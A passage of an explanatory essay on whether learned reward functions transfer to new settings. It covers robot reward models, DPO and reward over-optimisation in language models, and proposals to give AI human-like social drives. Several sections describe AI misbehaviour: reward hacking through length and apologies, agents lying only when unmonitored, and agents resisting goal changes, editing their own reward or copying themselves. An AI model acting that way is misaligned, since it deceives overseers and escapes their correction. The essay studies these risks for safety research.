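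Robometer also looked accurate before training. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy in simulation, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But in most of the failures, the robot had hardly moved anything. When the robot had used the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

To explain why both outcomes increased, Luo, Xu and colleagues use a formula for training with a penalty on straying from the starting policy. The best policy under such a penalty makes each possible run more or less likely according to its reward r:

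new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. In the simulator, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 over all runs. Successes and wrong drawers both scored well above average, so they should become more common. If every run gets the average score of its group and β is 0.5, successes should rise from 17% to roughly 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to roughly 23%. In actual training, they reached 27% and 25%.

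This suggests that developers can check for the problem before training by running the starting policy, labeling its failures, and seeing whether any harmful kind scores higher than the runs it would replace. The prediction held in all nine of the study's main comparisons, and the researchers made seven of these predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong block 20% of the time before training and 69% after.

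The check works only for failures that someone has thought to label. The repair in the table is also limited because it needs a simulator that can put all the other objects back in place and redraw the scene before Robometer scores it.

### Losing track of progress

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best were good at judging finished attempts. Among several attempts at the same task, three of them gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half expected by chance.

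The models were much worse at detecting when a robot undid its own progress, for example by knocking over a shelf it had been filling. GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames at a time, detected 36% of such setbacks, and only a third of the setbacks it flagged were real. The smaller RoboReward model detected 4%. None of the models could flag when the camera angle hid what mattered, and most of those that compared pairs of frames kept reporting progress when it did.

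A common test misses this weakness. It measures how closely a model's scores rise with time in successful videos, and Robometer reached 0.94 out of 1 on new scenes in its own study. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a model tracking only elapsed time would score 1. Makiievskyi's team had suspected the same shortcut in the Procgen games.

How accurate a reward function must be depends on how it is used. Choosing the best of ten finished attempts only requires ranking them correctly. Training an agent on the reward step by step is more demanding, because training also reinforces runs in which the score rises but the task doesn't get done.

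### A learned reward on the road network

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to route recommendation, a problem with hundreds of millions of states and recorded trips. They report a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide and call their work the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

The system learns drivers' preferences from past trips as a reward function, then uses it to find the best route for each new trip. The reduction in storage that Sapora and colleagues described is very large at this scale. With 100 million states, a policy that stored a separate choice for every destination in each state would need 10¹⁶ entries.

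Route planning also avoids the main drawback of reward transfer, the need to learn again in the target setting. The map already shows where each turn leads, so a computer can plan the trip without anyone having to try bad roads. Planning still takes computation. Simple planners that assume drivers always take the best route need little of it, while policies that allow for some randomness in drivers' choices are more robust but need a lot. Barnes and colleagues' method has an adjustable planning horizon that trades robustness against computation.

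If a road closes, the map changes but the preferences can stay the same, much like the reward in the rewired corridor. Few problems have such a good map, though. The 16–24% figure also measures the improvement in routes, without comparing a learned reward to a transferred policy.

### Language models leave the reward behind

Developers of language models use a learned reward in training and then release only the policy. In the usual procedure, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model is the policy. It writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. When a user asks something unlike any training prompt, the policy answers without the reward model. A chatbot's good behaviour on unfamiliar questions is therefore evidence that its policy generalises.

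Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the human comparisons themselves, and the result still implies a reward:

implied reward = β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the trained policy and π₀ is the reference model. A response gets a high reward if training has made it more likely. Without the reference model, this would be the reward λ log π(a|s) from Cao and colleagues' formula, which only encodes a policy.

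Comparing DPO's implied reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences is therefore a rough test of whether rewards generalise better than policies. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) measured how often each kind of reward scored the preferred response higher. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but in five settings with different data, DPO's implied reward was less accurate than the explicit model, by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

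The explicit reward did only slightly better than the implicit one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rates the generalisation of explicit reward models as "strong" and says that implicit ones generalise poorly, but a 3% gap doesn't support such a sharp contrast. Ranking two finished responses is also easier than guiding a policy that can write anything, as the wrong-drawer example showed for robots.

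### Is checking easier to learn than generating?

A separate reward model learns from the same comparisons that could train the policy directly, so it can't contain more information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines, in theory and in experiments, several explanations for why using one might still help. The results best supported the idea that checking an answer often takes a simpler rule than producing one. If so, people's comparisons are enough to learn the checking rule, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best under some simple checking rule.

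Suppose, for example, that there are a million possible policies but only 16 simple rules for judging them, each with its own best policy. If every comparison eliminates half of the remaining candidates, finding the right rule takes 4 comparisons, while choosing directly among the policies takes about 20. Once the rule is known, the agent can find the best policy for it by practising, without asking for more comparisons.

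This is a modern version of Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is the most succinct definition of a task. It has the same weak point, because the method will choose a wrong rule if the standard people care about isn't one of the 16 simple rules. It also implies that a separate reward model should help little where checking an answer is as hard as generating one, as it may be for honest advice.

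*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) accepts that language models trained with a separate reward model may outperform those trained with DPO because checking an answer is easier than generating one. But it finds that this doesn't explain why explicit reward models are more accurate than implicit ones, and looks for the cause in how the two kinds of model are built. So easier checking may help developers find a good policy for the problem at hand without making the reward any more reliable in new settings.

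### Optimising a reward for too long

Even in the setting it was made for, a reward model can become a poor guide once a policy has trained on it for long enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this over-optimisation in 2023 and found, according to the textbook, that as the policy trains, its score from the reward model can keep rising while its score from a better, "gold-standard" reward model levels off and then falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the amount of optimisation. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this down, but each round helps less than the one before.

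*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case with a language model trained for legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Responses grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. This fits several studies, cited in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), in which reward models gave higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores, and the policy kept producing them until training collapsed.

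Such a bias can become harmful when the environment changes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true quality of a response and s is an irrelevant feature that correlated with quality in the training data. Suppose α is 0.5 and s is length, scaled from 0 to 1. If long responses are the good ones, the learned reward ranks everything correctly. But if the new setting has a good short response (q = 1, s = 0) and a poor long one (q = 0.2, s = 1), they score 0.5 and 0.6, so a policy trained on the reward will learn to write the poor one.

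Language-model developers limit over-optimisation by penalising the policy for moving away from its reference model. The reference model already behaves sensibly, so staying close to it rules out most of the strange responses that a reward model might overrate. Learned rewards are therefore usable in language models partly because of a transferred policy, which an agent starting from scratch in a new environment does not have.

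### What published systems leave out

None of these robot studies compared a robot trained from scratch on the frozen reward with one trained for the same amount of time starting from the old policy. The banana test comes closest, but it compares the old policy alone with the old policy plus the reward. It is therefore good evidence for adding a learned reward to a policy, but it provides almost no evidence about replacing the policy.

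*RoboScape-R* (2025) provides limited evidence that a reward can transfer better than the policy trained on it. In new scenes, a hand-written reward still gave sensible scores for a robot's attempts, but the policy trained on it sometimes failed to lower the gripper or place the object. Russell predicted this pattern in 1998. However, a policy trained on a different reward, from a model that predicts what the robot will see, succeeded in the new scenes without retraining, so policies can transfer too.

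Published systems also tend to be the ones that worked, and failures appear mostly when someone else's study uses a reward model for comparison. RoboReward raised success on a drawer task from 10% to 80% in its own study. In Robometer's study, a smaller version of RoboReward left success on the two-stage task at 20%. On the one-stage task it reached 55%, against Robometer's 85%, because it often gave the top score to the wrong behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Robots trained with Robometer, in turn, learned to open the wrong drawer. *Dream2Reward* (2026) tested another reward model, Robo-Dopamine, on closing a simulated microwave. Among the fifth of training checkpoints that Robo-Dopamine scored highest, the true success rate was 0.5%. Each of these later studies was promoting its own method or argument, so it may have chosen tasks that put the other model at a disadvantage.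 Even so, a reward model's first publication probably overstates how well it will do on someone else's robot.

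## The human case and the proposals to give AI social drives

Humans are the best-known example of a reward function working far from where it arose. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, says that the brain learns by reinforcement and that evolution supplied its reward function as a set of innate drives. These drives make pain bad, for example, and eating when hungry good. He locates them mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Each person then uses other parts of the brain to learn how to behave in surroundings that did not exist when those drives evolved.

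The parts correspond to those of a search over reward functions:

| Search in simulation | Human case |
|---|---|
| Outer loop | Natural selection |
| Fitness | Success in passing on genes |
| Reward function | Innate drives |
| Inner loop | Learning within a lifetime |
| Policy | A person's skills and habits |
| Source environment | The surroundings in which humans evolved |
| Target environment | A modern city |

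Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain really does reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks much of that argument is about how broadly to define the term.

His example of transfer is driving. Evolution produced the human brain about 100,000 years before the first car, yet a person can learn to drive with little instruction and a week of practice. He estimates that teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion.

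Readers of his post objected that the drives explain little of this gap. A learner driver already has evolved vision and many years of everyday experience, including watching other people drive. Engineers have also spent more than a century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human drivers, who often drove recklessly in the early decades. An agent with a frozen reward function wouldn't normally enter a new environment that had been rebuilt to suit it.

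### Drives that misfire and drives that still work

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, treats human evolution as a warning. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes his point that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and couldn't reason about how either would spread their genes. When humans became able to reason about it, they didn't adopt spreading their genes as a goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food for its own sake. A taste for sugar, for example, presumably led foragers to ripe fruit, but in a supermarket it leads many people to eat more than is good for them.

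In these cases the reward function transferred unchanged. People still pursue what their ancestors pursued, but doing so no longer has the same effect on fitness. Retraining the policy on the same reward wouldn't help, because a child who grows up near a supermarket learns to find sweets more efficiently. A developer who freezes a reward function takes the same risk, because the things it rewards may stop leading to what the developer wanted.

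Other drives still produce much of what they produced before. Byrnes's main reason for optimism is that human drives lead to compassion and norm-following, at least sometimes. Parents in cities still look after their children, and people care about pets and strangers on other continents. Devotion to a pet may be as much of a failure as condom use in terms of reproductive fitness, but it is encouraging for someone who hopes to build a caring machine.

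Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, disputes that evolution failed. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that it doesn't matter whether people consciously try to spread their genes, because only the result counts.

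Critics replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more young than other members of the species will spread to the whole species, even if each extra copy slightly reduces everyone's number of young and the species shrinks or dies out as a result. By the standard of relative gene frequency, people who could raise more children and choose not to are failing. Another reader objected that this standard would give a perfect score to a gene that every individual carried after the population had fallen from a million to ten. Cannell replied that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are a success by any reasonable one.

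Contraception may also be a poor example of a sudden break. Cannell notes that people have used something like condoms for at least 5,000 years, and infanticide and neglect also limited family sizes. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Evolution seems to have given people separate desires for sex, children and many other things, and the balance among them has long depended on circumstances. Foragers, for whom children were a burden, tended to have fewer than farmers, who could put them to work. Small modern families may come from the same balancing of desires in new circumstances.

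That history undermines the claim that human motives suddenly changed, but Soares's warning requires only that the same motives came to have different consequences. Much of the remaining dispute is about what evolution's goal was, although evolution has no goal. The example of birth control is relevant to developers because they do have goals. They can select a reward function for its effects and later lose those effects, even though the function still trains the same behaviour.

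### What one species can show

Humans show that at least one combination of reward function, learner and upbringing can produce compassion, even in surroundings very different from the original ones. We can't tell from this how common such combinations are. Almost everyone has roughly the same drives, so eight billion people amount to many tests of a single reward function.

Those tests do at least cover a wide range of environments, and the results vary. Changing attitudes to slavery show that people with much the same drives can grow up with very different ideas of how to treat others, and children who suffer extreme neglect can develop very badly. These differences would be hard to explain if the reward function alone determined how people behaved.

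We also see only the survivors. Selection looks good at finding drives that suit an animal's environment partly because animals with unsuitable drives left few descendants. The same applies to intelligent species. If nine out of ten died out because their drives misfired, the tenth would still look back on a history of success. Cannell acknowledges this effect, but argues that if such failures were common, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by intelligent dinosaurs, for example. We haven't found any, but that would also be the case if no other species on Earth had ever become intelligent enough to build them.

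The comparison with AI may also be weak because humans' sudden gain in abilities happened for reasons specific to evolution, as Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* If so, that gain is little evidence of whether an AI's abilities would outgrow its training in the same way. Optimists and pessimists both use the analogy, so his objection weakens the cases for and against social drives.

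Human history doesn't let us compare rewards with policies either. Children inherit drives, but they also copy adults, follow rules and learn from books, which pass on behaviour that earlier generations worked out. People therefore transfer both a reward function and much of a policy. No one has tested how much compassion people would show if they grew up with only their inherited drives.

### Building social drives into a machine

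Byrnes distinguishes two ways to make a safe AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Developers could choose a specific goal and try to make the AGI pursue it. Alternatively, they could work out how human social drives operate, build similar ones into the AGI, and rely on those drives to produce good goals as it learns. He calls the result a "social-instinct AGI" and sums up the plan in a formula:

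suitable social instincts + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals

Developers wouldn't have to copy every human drive, and might leave out jealousy and strengthen compassion. But drives may share parts, so removing one could remove another. A sense of fairness, for example, might grow out of the same reactions as jealousy, though nobody knows yet whether it does.

The plan depends on knowledge that doesn't exist, so Byrnes calls for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet changing the reward function can reverse what an agent learns. The game-playing program AlphaZero will become extremely good at losing if it is rewarded for losing instead of winning. Byrnes has worked for years on how human drives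 produce compassion, and he describes his answer as a set of hypotheses that need much more data. He also says there may be no reward function that would make an AGI care about people.

Byrnes argues that a search through simulations would still need theory to supply a set of reward functions that contains some good ones. Someone could put many agents in worlds where they benefit from cooperating, try thousands of reward functions and keep those that train the kindest agents. But the search can only pick from the candidates it has. If a reward function has 100 adjustable settings and every combination of them trains a dangerous agent, a better search method won't help.

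He does see a use for trial and error after that. People's drives vary in strength, and extremes tend to go badly, so the right strengths would be hard to calculate in advance. Simulations could help set them, but the tests would differ from the real world. In his example, an AI might feel compassion for other AIs but none for humans. It would pass every test of kindness in a simulation where every other character is an AI.

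### Sealed test worlds and simulated instincts

Cannell proposed in 2022 to test brain-like AI in simulated worlds. Developers would keep information about the outside world from the agents so that they couldn't work out that they were in a test. They would then compare designs by how altruistically the agents behaved and improve the better ones. This is close to the simplest form of the alignment hope, but Cannell would select whole agent designs, including how an agent learns and how it understands others, so his plan doesn't require a reward function to work in a different kind of learner.

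Altruism needs a definition that carries over from simulated characters to people. Cannell has suggested empowerment, which means increasing someone's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. An agent could pursue this without learning the details of human values, so it might transfer better than a reward for particular outcomes, such as getting a partner to a green square. The objection is that the easiest way to make people more able to achieve any goal may be to change them drastically, and they could lose their present goals in the process. Cannell answers that a powerful AI would find it easier to upgrade itself and act on people's behalf. That may be right, but a test in a simulated village wouldn't show which route is easier.

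Sealing off the test world protects the developers and makes the agents' behaviour more informative, but it also widens the gap between the source and target environments. An agent that has never heard of computers can't copy itself to another machine or edit its own reward function, so its behaviour in the test world provides little direct evidence of whether it would do so if it could. The simulated wind raised the same problem, because the experts couldn't change the wind and so their behaviour couldn't show how they valued it.

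Volunteers from an effective altruism group in Hamburg started the aintelope project in 2022 to build Byrnes's framework in a toy world. They wanted to show first that a fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in one agent, and then that a few instincts can shape prosocial behaviour in a group. They also wanted to measure whether instincts shorten training. By August 2022 they had a simple agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and elsewhere.

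By early 2024, the team had built a simulated savanna, run experiments on learning speed, rewritten much of its code and found funding for two researchers. It had not reported results on prosocial behaviour or transfer. Even if the team achieved all its original aims, the transfer question would remain open, because those aims concern what instincts can do in the world where the team tunes them.

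### The right reward and the wrong goal

All these proposals assume that an agent which learns from a good reward function will come to want good things. It may not. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the right even though they were correctly rewarded for getting the coin. Byrnes gives the human example that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but these people have learned to value other things and never take it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's reward.

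This is sensible from our point of view, but to someone who programmed the reward function, the agent has escaped it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, meaning that an agent avoids situations that would change what it wants. An AI might also prevent such changes more directly, for example by editing its own code to stop further learning. He expects AIs with goals for the distant future to resist changes to those goals by default. Similarly, a campaigner against nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because he would then stop campaigning.

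Supporters of reward transfer can reply that training in the target environment should correct a wrong goal, since the frozen reward function keeps scoring the agent's behavior. This works for a CoinRun agent, which can't avoid the correction, but less well for an agent that understands how it is being trained and may be able to avoid it.

More training also gives an agent more opportunity to find mistakes in its reward function, and the better its desires match that function, the more likely it is to exploit them. Byrnes suggests that if human approval is part of the reward, a capable agent might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. But stopping the training early leaves the agent with desires that may not extend sensibly to new situations, and he offers no general solution. A developer who transfers a frozen reward function would therefore have to decide when the agent has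 learned enough from it, without a reliable way to tell.

### Punishing lies or punishing getting caught

Byrnes objects to ordinary reward functions mainly because they respond only to what an agent visibly does or to the resulting state of the world. He calls these rewards "behaviourist". A designer may intend to penalise lying, but the penalty can apply only when someone detects the lie, so the reward function penalises getting caught.

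Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a successful lie and −10 for being caught, and someone checks 20% of its conversations. If the agent can't tell which conversations are checked, lying every time earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Honesty earns 0, so training teaches the agent to be honest. If it can tell, it does best by being honest in the checked conversations and lying in the others, which earns an average of 0.8. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't change this, because the agent is never caught. Checking 95% of conversations lowers its average to 0.05, but lying is still the better choice in the other 5%.

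A simulator can record everything an agent does, so the reward function can penalize every lie, and agents trained there may turn out honest. But if developers freeze that reward function and use it to train new agents where no such record exists, it can penalize only the lies that the available checks catch, and the new agents learn which lies go undetected. Transferring the honest policy instead avoids this at first, though any further training on the same reward would bring the problem back.

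Byrnes illustrates the human alternative with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers him deals that would harm aliens too far away for him ever to meet, and nobody will ever know what he chose. He would accept a speck of dust in one alien's eye to save 100,000 people from HIV, but he wouldn't destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his wife a bubble tea. An agent with a behaviourist reward would have no reason to refuse, because nobody would ever find out and penalise it.

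His explanation is that human compassion responds to thoughts. When he thinks about the aliens' suffering, he feels bad at once, whether or not anyone is watching. He suggests that this works roughly as follows:

1. Fixed circuits in the brainstem detect signs that a person is present, such as a face or a voice.
2. While those signs are there, another part of the brain learns which of our thoughts go with the presence of a person.
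3. When nobody is there, this part stops learning, but it keeps responding to thoughts.
4. Thinking about someone who is suffering far away can therefore still trigger the displeasure that came from being near them.

The pause in step 3 is essential. If learning continued while people were absent, the brain would learn that nothing bad follows from harming people who are out of sight, and compassion for them would fade.

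This is the most specific proposal for how a social reward could extend to new situations. It changes what transfer would involve because part of the reward function is itself learned, so developers would have to choose between freezing that part and letting it learn again in the target environment. If frozen, it may fail to recognise the people there, and relearning works only if the fixed signals pick out the right beings. A detector for simulated characters might respond to other programs and ignore humans, which would produce the misplaced compassion that worries Byrnes.

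The proposal also needs a way to read an AI's thoughts reliably enough to reward them, and training would tend to make that reading less reliable. People can avoid some displeasure by not thinking about who made their clothes. An agent that learns the same habit would score well without caring about anyone. Byrnes himself argues that rewarding thoughts is necessary but not sufficient, and he gives curiosity as an example of a drive that responds to thoughts but makes misalignment worse.

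### Bodies and childhoods

Human drives evolved in creatures with faces, long childhoods and neighbours of about equal strength. An AI might have none of these. Soares argues that kindness depends on such details. For example, people may feel others' pain partly because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use for themselves. An AI with different machinery could learn from the same social rewards to pursue an easier substitute, such as a good reputation, that earns the same reward in training without any concern for others.

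One reasonable reply is that developers could build in the shared machinery if it turns out to matter. But that would mean the reward function isn't enough by itself. Developers would have to transfer part of the learner too, and the reward would lose some of the independence from the agent that made it attractive.

Upbringing raises a similar difficulty. Byrnes rejects the idea that a loving family could make any AI treat people kindly. He notes that wolves and chimpanzees, which lack human social drives, sometimes maul people even when raised in human homes. He also warns against assuming that the drives alone would be enough, and an AI's early experience would be unlike any child's.

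Giving an AI a human childhood would be slow. Byrnes considers a brain-like AI that runs 1,000 times as fast as a person and could gain 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of conversation with people, those alone would take about 30 weeks. A company that skipped the conversations would finish far sooner. He suggests that an AI might learn mostly by watching videos, which can run at high speed, but says he doesn't know whether this would work.

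### Growing up after deployment

An agent that starts from a reward function has to learn its values, and if it does so after deployment, it may do harm before it has learned them. Human children also do harm while they learn, but a toddler is weak, slow and watched by adults who can physically stop it. An AGI might be able to do harm at scale before it had learned from its social drives not to. An AI running 1,000 times as fast as its supervisors would live through about six weeks of its own time during each hour of theirs.

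Some mistakes also leave an agent no chance to learn from them. Byrnes gives the examples of an agent planning to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function. The reward can penalise such a plan only after the agent has carried it out, when the penalty may no longer affect it. Developers can let an agent learn from failures in a maze or with a walking robot, but social drives are meant for situations where some failures would be unacceptable.

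Developers could let the agent develop in a simulation and deploy it only afterwards. This is much safer, but it means deploying a trained policy, whose good behaviour depends on how well it generalises. They could combine the two approaches by starting with a trained policy, restricting what it can do, and letting it keep learning from the frozen reward under supervision. Language-model developers already use a mild version of this when they penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. The restrictions would have to hold until the agent's values were good enough. Developers can judge that only from its behaviour or by reading its thoughts, so an agent that had learned to avoid getting caught would seem ready too early.

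### Rewards that nobody understands

Neither evolution nor an automated search has to produce drives that people can understand. A large reward network could score well in simulation without anyone knowing what it rewards. But smaller networks and readable code are easier to inspect. The shared reward network that evolved in Cleanup was tiny, and language models can write rewards as code.

However, reading a reward function isn't enough to predict the behaviour it will produce. In the simulated population that evolved a taste for poison, all of the reward's few weights were visible, but they didn't show why the weight for poison was positive. Behaviour depends on the reward, the learner and the environment together, so even a complete list of human drives wouldn't tell us how an AI with those drives would treat people.

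Byrnes makes this point about safety arguments in general. An AI won't resemble humans in every respect, so developers can't predict its behaviour just by looking at people. They need to understand how drives and experience combine to form values, and then reason about what a different mind would learn. He opposes trying to produce kind AGIs by blind evolutionary search in worlds that reward cooperation for the same reason. The resulting AGIs wouldn't resemble humans closely enough for developers to predict their behaviour from ours, and the search wouldn't show developers how the AGIs' values form.
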